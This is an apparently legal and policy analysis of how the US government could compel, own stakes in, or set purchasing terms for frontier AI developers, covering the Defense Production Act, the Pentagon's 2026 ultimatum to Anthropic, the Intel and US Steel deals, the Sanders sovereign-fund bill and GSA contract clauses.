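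In early December 2026 all of these powers are in force, but most of them expire on December 11. The latest extension is a single sentence in a stopgap spending law that replaces "September 30, 2026" with the new date (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). It was the third short extension in under a year, and the Act had lapsed in October and part of November 2025. Congress is now negotiating another stopgap, which the White House reportedly wants to run until March 31, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress again included a provision to do so.

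If the Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone. Four sections of the Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They include one on voluntary agreements and one that shields companies from damages when they break other contracts to obey an order.

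A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for five years and narrow Title I, which lets the president issue priority orders whenever he "deems" them necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he could issue them only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August it had no counterpart in the Senate. The new condition may not restrain presidents much, since they declare national emergencies readily and dozens are in force.

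### The reporting duty of 2023

The first use of the Act on frontier AI was fairly mild. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the government's power to collect information under Title VII. Companies had to notify the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

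The order let officials see what the companies were doing but gave them no power to stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024 but didn't finish it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Cairo Review argues that the order still made it normal to treat frontier models and large clusters as national security matters. That seems overstated, given that the reporting duty lasted only fifteen months and the next president cancelled it immediately.

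### The threat against Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the Trump administration threatened a much more coercive use of the Act. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, they said, they might declare the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Act and use its software anyway, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg Law (*US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Experts told the Associated Press that this use of the Act would be unprecedented and could be challenged in court (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

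Hegseth did not publish a draft order, so outsiders don't know exactly what he would have demanded. Rozenshtein infers that he meant Title I, the part of the act with real power to compel. The two threats are also hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to military systems and the other that its product is essential to the military.

Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen the supply chain designation and a government-wide ban instead. Baker has written that having a power like this available can be enough to get a company to cooperate, but Anthropic kept its limits. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but they did so before the ultimatum, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the threat worked.

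Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim responded to the threat by warning that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). The unanimous House committee vote seven weeks later suggests that the consensus survived, at least for an Act with a narrower Title I.

### Could an order remove the usage limits?

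The government can use a rated order to move to the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells, and it regularly does this for software. The law would have been easy to apply if the Pentagon had only wanted faster service, but it wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and the dispute is about whether that is the same product.

Government lawyers would say that Claude without usage restrictions is the same service Anthropic already sells, because the restrictions are in the contract and deleting a clause doesn't change the model's weights or abilities. They could also invoke the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them, so an order for unrestricted Claude is for something it doesn't make.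 It could add that the Pentagon agreed to those limits when it first bought the service.

The Commerce Department's regulations give Anthropic limited protection. They let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. But both exceptions apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's paraphrase. Hegseth could not have given that direction himself, but the commerce secretary, who works for the same president, could. In court Anthropic would probably have to rely on the Act itself.

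Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language slightly favors the government in this argument. That seems right as a reading of the text. But Congress wrote that text when the conditions on a shipment of copper concerned its quantity and destination, and a judge might doubt that it meant to let officials rewrite a supplier's rules on surveillance. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, would strengthen that doubt. The Court had used the doctrine shortly before the ultimatum to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

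### Could an order force a company to retrain a model?

Deleting the clause might not give the military what it wants, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are built into the weights. In jhallard's scenario, the government wins access to Claude on its own terms, finds that the model still won't help with some targeting and surveillance tasks, and only then demands a retrained version.

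The government has a weaker case for ordering a company to retrain a model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have taken the view that they can make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't normally produce. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and it has not. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" covers the development of critical technology. It could also cite Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic announced in 2025 for national-security customers, which refuse less often when handling classified material. If Anthropic already adjusts refusals for the government, retraining looks a little less like a new line of business.

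The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request, saying the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give. This precedent only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps, while the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies to act.

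Anthropic could also argue that choosing how a model responds is editorial judgement, and that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing it to train a model on values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The courts have not settled whether it covers training an AI model.

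Even a valid order would be hard to enforce. Jhallard points out that officials can't specify the result they want, as they could for a ventilator, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its general ability. A company could deliver a model that met the wording of the order but worked badly. The model would also lose value quickly, since jhallard expects it to fall behind its closed-source competitors within about three months. The government would need a new order, and perhaps a new lawsuit, for each generation of models.

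A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can be granted within days. Losing the case would hurt the government beyond the one contract, because every other developer would learn how little the Act can compel.

### Could control of computing power amount to a ban?

The government could take computing power instead of giving developers orders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president who set up a government AI project might use the Act to monopolize the computing resources it needed. That could in effect ban private companies from training frontier models without nationalizing them. She adds that the idea fits a literal reading of the Act but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

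The literal reading is quite strong. Chips are physical goods, like the metals the government rationed in the 1950s, and a few companies supply nearly all of them. Officials could give the project's orders a DX rating, and chip makers and cloud companies would have to fill them first. Those suppliers would have little reason to resist, because the Act protects them from liability to customers whose orders are delayed. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines while giving priority to military work. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out Eastern's award of about $24.5 million and held that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal orders.

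The government may not be able to afford to do this with rated orders, because it has to pay for what it orders. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Defense Department requested a total of about $30.4 billion under the Act, less than 4% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing power. A government project could delay private companies by buying the next batch of chips, but buying enough to stop them would require a very large appropriation from Congress.

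Allocation orders would avoid the purchase price, since officials could cap the computing power available for private training. But before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. He could easily find that advanced chips are scarce. It would be much harder to show that the military needs all the chips private developers would otherwise use, particularly if the real aim was to stop the developers. A cap that left data centres idle would serve no defence supply need, and their owners would probably sue for compensation.

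The Act is therefore better suited to diverting computing power to a government project than to halting frontier training. Its reach abroad is also doubtful, so a developer that could rent foreign data centres might keep training there unless the government also used export controls.

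## Minority stakes, golden shares and board seats

A compulsory order ends when the company has filled it, but ownership rights last longer, and a government can acquire them separately. It can hold a passive stake, which brings money and little else, hold a veto over named decisions, or get people it trusts onto the board. The US government has used all three in other industries, and the terms of those arrangements are the best guide to what it might ask of an AI developer.

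### Intel: a stake without a voice

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The government had already promised Intel the money. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), about $5.7 billion of it was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel got the grant money sooner and with fewer conditions, but it had to issue stock below the market price, which diluted its existing shareholders.

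The US government received ordinary voting shares in Intel, under a contract that restricts how it votes. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC that non-voting shares would limit the government's power. Under the contract, the government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board doesn't recommend. It may vote freely only on proposals that would breach the agreement, stop Intel from complying with it, or badly damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel also announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information.

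The government's pledge to vote its large block of shares with Intel's board makes the board harder to remove, and Intel warned its other shareholders that they would lose influence. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Intel can still sell the foundry, but the warrant makes a sale more expensive. If Intel's stake fell below 51% while its shares traded at $30, the government could make about $2.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

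Intel's filing lists other risks. The company earned 76% of its 2024 revenue from customers outside the United States, and foreign governments might now apply their subsidy laws to it. A later Congress or court might also decide that the deal was unauthorized. An AI developer with the US government as a shareholder could expect similar trouble abroad, especially from customers who already worry that Washington can cut off their access.

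### US Steel: vetoes without money

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in a deal worth $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked it on security grounds in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, set out the main terms. Nippon promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028, and US Steel issued the government a golden share. The share pays no dividend and the government can't transfer it. It lets the government appoint one director and block:

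- cuts to the investment that Nippon promised
- a change of the company's name or headquarters
- a move of its legal home outside the United States
- the transfer of production or jobs abroad
- significant purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing

Governments more often keep golden shares when they privatize a company. Britain has one in the arms maker BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales. They are rare in the United States. American officials reviewing a foreign takeover have often asked for a say in plant closures or board appointments, but if the company broke its promise, they had to seek penalties afterwards. A golden share makes the government an active shareholder that can decide such matters itself, according to Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves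 Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025). Under US Steel's charter, a decision taken without the required consent is void from the start, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*.

The charter also gives the vetoes to Donald Trump by name for as long as he is president. Otherwise they belong to the Treasury and Commerce departments, S&P Global reports. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) told the company that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the share. He delegated the vetoes to a Commerce Department under secretary and put a lawyer from that department on the board. The agreement calls this directorship independent, but the lawyer keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

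The veto had already had an effect by then. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, then reversed the decision within weeks. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics. That is the government's own account, and the local congresswoman also claimed credit. Still, a company that knows the government can veto its plan has good reason to back down before the veto is used.

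A golden share in an AI developer could cover decisions such as publishing model weights, moving them abroad, selling the company to a foreign buyer or launching a model that had failed a security test. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would want one. Such a veto would be harder to operate than the one over US Steel, because closing a steel plant takes months and is publicly visible, whereas a developer can change how a model behaves in an afternoon. A short list of vetoes would miss many important decisions, and a long one would require officials to approve routine engineering. The government would also need something to offer in exchange for the share. Nippon accepted the golden share in US Steel because it could not complete its purchase without the president's approval.

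### The boards of foreign-owned defence contractors

The government can also shape a company's board without owning shares. A company needs a facility security clearance before it can do classified work. If a foreign owner could use its control to reach classified information, the Defense Department won't leave that clearance in place unless the company agrees to limits on the owner's power.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent may put some of its own people on the American subsidiary's board, but US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company must outnumber them. These outside directors and the cleared executives on the board form a security committee that keeps classified information and controlled technology away from the parent. BAE Systems runs its large American subsidiary this way. Under a proxy agreement, which is stricter, at least three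 cleared citizens cast the parent's votes and run the business without its involvement. The parent keeps the profits under both agreements, but under a proxy agreement it has a say only over a few major events, such as a merger, a bankruptcy or the sale of most of the company.

The parent usually nominates the outside directors and the government approves them. These directors have a special duty to protect secrets, but they are not federal officials and don't take instructions on what to build or whom to sell it to. US Steel's agreement uses part of this arrangement, with a committee of three independent directors who report to both the board and the government.

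The rules on foreign owners barely affect American AI developers today. OpenAI has taken money from an Abu Dhabi investment fund and Anthropic from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, but a small foreign shareholder without a board seat normally requires only a formal resolution by the company's board. A law could extend these rules to companies that hold especially dangerous systems, whoever owns them. Cleared directors could then read classified intelligence about attempts to steal the weights and press managers to spend more on protecting them. They would be less useful for deciding whether to release a model to the public, since keeping secrets is a different job from judging risks to the public.

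### The talks of 2026

OpenAI was the first to propose a federal stake in AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, pitched the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025, and that OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a public wealth fund in April 2026. During this period, the government was also acquiring shares in other companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 federal investment deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, in defence, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals.

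The public debate grew quickly in June. Senator Bernie Sanders announced his half-ownership plan in a video on June 1 (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters that this would make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). People in the industry were thinking of much smaller stakes of 1 to 5% (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Anthropic had proposed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, but it stayed out of the talks, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

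Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that a 2025 tax law created. Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that the advisers had not decided, and that a meeting with company heads, which Trump had said was coming, had not happened yet. In mid-June the White House still had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares, according to Fortune (2026).

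On July 2, news organizations reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% government stake with the Trump administration. OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar shares, and one possibility was to put the shares into Trump Accounts. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the two sides had not set any terms.

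No agreement seems to have followed. As of early December 2026, the federal government apparently owns no part of any frontier AI developer, and none of the five classes of stock in Anthropic's October filing is meant for the government. In its deal, Intel could exchange shares for billions of dollars in grants it had already been promised. OpenAI has no comparable grants due, so in an agreement with the government it would be giving shares away, presumably for goodwill or for something the agreement didn't mention.

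### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on June 18. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The bill would therefore cover chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers.

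Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of its stock. To give the state a fraction s of its stock, a company with N existing shares must issue sN/(1 − s) new ones, which equals N for a half stake. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out. Shareholders would keep their shares, but each would own half as much of the company as before.

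The bill also taxes every later issue of shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company worth V sells new shares to investors for K in cash, at a fair price. The company is then worth V + K, and the fund still owns half because the company has to give it matching shares. The fund's stake rises from V/2 to (V + K)/2, so it gains K/2 without paying anything, and the earlier private shareholders lose the same amount. This rule would have moved roughly $59 billion to the fund when Anthropic raised about $118 billion in November. Companies would probably respond by borrowing more and issuing less stock. The rule also covers shares given to employees, so stock would become a much more expensive way to keep researchers.

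A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, and could not have worked for one in the two years before joining or work for one in the five years after leaving. The Supreme Court has in recent years struck down or suspended several similar limits on the president's power to fire officials, so the commission might be less independent than the bill intends.

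The commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives on each board as those votes allowed. The bill gives the commission and its representatives five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Representatives could pursue these goals even against the financial interests of the company and its other owners, and nobody could sue them for it. This is a large exception to the loyalty that directors ordinarily owe the company and its shareholders. Without it, a representative who voted to delay a profitable model could face a lawsuit.

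Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI, although large corporate separations usually take a year or more. Google would presumably have to spin off its AI business, and SpaceX would have to spin off xAI. A company that paid too little tax would owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%.

The bill would also face a constitutional challenge. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes, including taxes on owning property, to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, and the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation in 1911. Opponents would answer that the activity only determines which companies pay, while the amount depends on who owns the stock. They would also argue that taking half of a company's shares is a taking of property that requires compensation,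 even if Congress calls it a tax. A court would have few precedents for a tax of this size that companies can pay only in shares.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. But Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to such a fund.

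### Five per cent and fifty per cent of one company

This example compares the two proposals using OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the valuation it was seeking in December. It assumes that a fund pays out 5% of its value every year, as the Sanders bill intends, and divides the money equally among 342 million US residents.

| | 5% passive stake | 50% voting stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
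| New shares for every 100 existing ones | 5.3 | 100 |
| Yearly payout | $3.1 billion | $31.3 billion |
| Payout per resident | About $9 | About $91 |
| Shareholder decisions it could block | None | Mergers, sale of the company, changes to the charter, election of directors |
| Board decisions it could block | None | With half the seats, any decision that comes to the board, including model launches and the choice of chief executive |

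The 5% column assumes Intel's voting terms. Even without them, a 5% holder could block a proposal only in a very close vote. A fund with exactly half the votes could defeat any proposal that needed a majority, but it couldn't pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice, many shareholders don't vote. If holders of 80% of the other shares voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%.

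Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model, so the fund's seats on the board would matter more than its votes at the annual meeting. Special shares complicate this because the bill would give the fund half of each class of stock. At Anthropic, the fund would receive one share matching the founders' controlling share and another matching the trust's. The bill doesn't specify how two holders would settle a disagreement over powers designed for one.

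Neither stake in OpenAI would do much for household incomes. Sen. Bernie Sanders's figures are larger because his bill covers so many companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the $7 trillion fund could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each. But a half share worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth less than a quarter of that, even at their December valuations. Most of the money would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other technology firms.

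It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Half of Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion at its December market value, and paying out 5% of that each year would take $55 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was running at about $7.4 billion a year in the third quarter, too little to pay dividends on that scale. Under the bill, the fund cannot be required to sell shares to make a payout. If it chose to sell 5% of its holding each year, its half stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years, and it would lose its guaranteed power to block decisions. Otherwise, Congress would have to borrow the money or raise other taxes until the companies earned much more.

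### When the regulator owns shares

If the government owned part of OpenAI, officials deciding whether to limit a new OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision, as Axios noted in July. They might be lenient with OpenAI or hard on its rivals.

The conflict of interest grows with the size of the public stake. If a delayed launch took 10% off OpenAI's value, a 5% stake would lose about $6.3 billion on paper, which is less than a thousandth of yearly federal spending. That seems too little to sway a decision about public safety. A 10% fall across a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and cut each resident's yearly payment by about $100, which voters and politicians would notice. The conflict is therefore worst under the fund, even though its sponsor most wants to restrain the companies.

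Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still lose half of whatever value the companies lost, and the people receiving its payments would have less to live on.

Defenders of public stakes can point out that the Treasury already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which is rather like a large non-voting stake in every American corporation. Few people think this prevents the government from regulating banks or drug companies. The comparison is partly fair, but the tax rate is the same for every company, whereas a government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would have a reason to favour OpenAI. OpenAI wants the government to hold similar stakes in its rivals, which would reduce that problem if they all agreed.

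The Trump administration has already mixed the two roles elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences. The government therefore earns money from granting licences that it is supposed to judge on national security. This conflict is more direct than the one a small passive stake would create, because the payment depends on the licensing decision.

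### Cronyism and common ownership

R Street, arguing against public ownership, warns of state capture and cronyism. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes how these might arise. A company could use the government's seat on its board to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Its suppliers might then put more effort into their relationship with the White House than into their products. The golden share in US Steel gives this worry some support, because the president personally holds the vetoes and the company therefore has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with him.

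The think tank also objects that one fund would own half of every competitor. It describes common ownership as generally illegal, but this is an overstatement, since large index funds routinely own shares in rival companies. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, does forbid the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and courts could apply that rule to different people acting for a single owner. The Sanders bill tries to address the danger by forbidding the commission from voting its shares in any way that coordinates how the companies compete.

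That prohibition is a serious problem for the bill, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If one developer slows down alone, its competitors can take its customers and overtake it, so people who fear a race usually want all the leading developers to slow down together. An owner of half of each company could arrange that more easily than almost anyone. But voting for the same delay at several competing companies would have the coordinating effect that the bill forbids. The commission could block a dangerous launch at one company, but it would probably need a separate law, or at least an exemption, to use its shares to slow the whole industry.

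### Are the companies buying insurance?

A company might offer the government shares because it wants protection. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The timing of the July reports fits this explanation, since they came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Altman had been proposing a stake since early 2025, so the delay can't have been the original motive.

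If a 5% stake made the government even slightly less likely to block OpenAI's models, or more likely to rescue the company in a crash, that insurance might still be worth more to shareholders than the $62.5 billion they gave up. Anthropic, which stayed out of the talks, faced an export control order a week after Trump's remarks about stakes. No public evidence connects the two events, but other companies may wonder whether declining such an offer is safe, which makes it hard to know how voluntary any gift of shares would be.

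The Sanders bill would stop the fund from giving money to a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from general revenue. Congress would face more pressure to do so if every household received a yearly payment from the companies' shares.

### Funds at arm's length, and a public alternative

Supporters of public stakes reply that a government can hold shares for the returns without using them for political ends. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in an ordinary company. It also invests only abroad, so the Norwegian state rarely regulates the companies it invests in. An American AI fund couldn't copy the second rule, because it would invest in American companies. It could still limit its influence by agreeing to vote with the board, as the US government did at Intel, or by splitting its votes in the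 same proportions as the other shareholders.

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which Sanders cites as a model, also differs from his plan in that it invests in a wide range of assets. It has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976. Its yearly payment to residents has varied, from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, but it doesn't depend on the share price of a few oil companies. A fund that held only AI stocks would do badly in a crash, just when people who lost their jobs in that crash needed the money. It could avoid this by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broader portfolio, but it would then give up its influence over the companies.

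Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, adds that a fund wouldn't compensate workers automatically. The government receives the income from the shares it holds now, but that income isn't set aside for any specific purpose. Congress would have to decide who should receive the money, and Schena doubts that Washington currently has the consensus or discipline to do this well.

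A fund with few or no votes would greatly weaken the objections about conflicts and cronyism. It would do nothing to make AI safer, but that seems acceptable because the government can pursue safety through a regulator that owns no shares and applies the same rules to every developer. The case for voting shares is strongest if Congress won't create such a regulator, but a Congress unwilling to regulate AI companies is very unlikely to take half of their stock.

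In their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for a different kind of public ownership. They favour public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run for the benefit of citizens. Swiss universities released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025, with its weights and training data open to inspection. A government that builds its own model avoids taking private property or profiting from a company it regulates, and citizens get an alternative if private companies treat them badly. However, Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, and catching up would cost a government hundreds of billions of dollars. A less capable public model could still be good enough for many schools and government offices, but it would give the state no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases.

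## Conditions in civilian government purchasing

A government that owns no shares in an AI developer can still refuse to buy models that don't meet its terms. These terms bind only companies that want the sale. In the United States, the president signs an order, the White House budget office turns it into instructions, an agency writes those into its contracts, and the developer adjusts its product. Because a developer usually trains one model and sells it to all its customers, a rule for government purchases can change the product for everyone. The clearest American attempt to set such terms began in July 2025 with an order against "woke AI".

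### From the order to the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. In the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he complained of an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. He also conceded that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order therefore works through purchasing. Agencies may buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

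- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

A vendor that breaks these terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays for removing the model. Much of the order's potential reach comes from the word "developed", because the training that shapes a model's answers for an agency usually shapes them for everyone.

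In December, the budget director, Russell Vought, issued a memorandum telling agencies how to carry this out. Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director renews it.

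Vought mostly asked for documents. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask about bias tests, content filters and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation). Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practical.

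The penalties could be more serious than the paperwork. Agencies should label these requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The label could also matter under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss, and its employees can sue on the government's behalf. Developers therefore have good reason to be careful about what they certify, even if the agency never tests the model.

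### The all-lawful-purposes clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from. In March 2026 it published a draft standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that went well beyond the order on bias. The draft included an all-lawful-purposes term, which lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, overriding the seller's own usage limits. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over the same demand, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

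The clause would give the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would be irrevocable for the length of the contract, so a developer who objected to some use could not cut the agency off. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause would also override any of the vendor's commercial terms that conflicted with it.

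A developer can restrict a model through a usage policy, filters around the model, or training. The draft would have overridden the usage policy and apparently required vendors to switch off any filters that enforced it. But GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals that came from training could presumably have stayed.

Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and an agency's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. This matters most where the law has few clear rules. For example, no statute clearly forbids federal agencies from buying people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and agencies have done so. A developer whose policy bans mass surveillance could object if an agency used its model to search such data, but under the March draft the objection would have had no force.

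A respectable argument for the clause is that voters can remove officials who misuse a lawful power but have no say over a developer's usage policy. The argument is weaker when the public doesn't know what the agency is doing.

Companies objected strongly, and GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) explains that the June draft limited the licence to the purposes in each contract and to features the vendor already sold commercially. GSA released the final text in late September. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reviews the changes and reports no return of either provision. The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Without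 the broad licence, however, the clause contains much less that could conflict with a vendor's usage policy.

### What GSA finally required

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before it finishes formal rulemaking. GSA had rewritten nearly every contested term since March.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
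|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI, or uses it on the contract | A language model processes government data | The government is buying a product in which a language model matters |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | A duty to "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Foreign models | Banned | Contractors must favour models under US control | Some foreign-control rules remain, with relief for fully open models |
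| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

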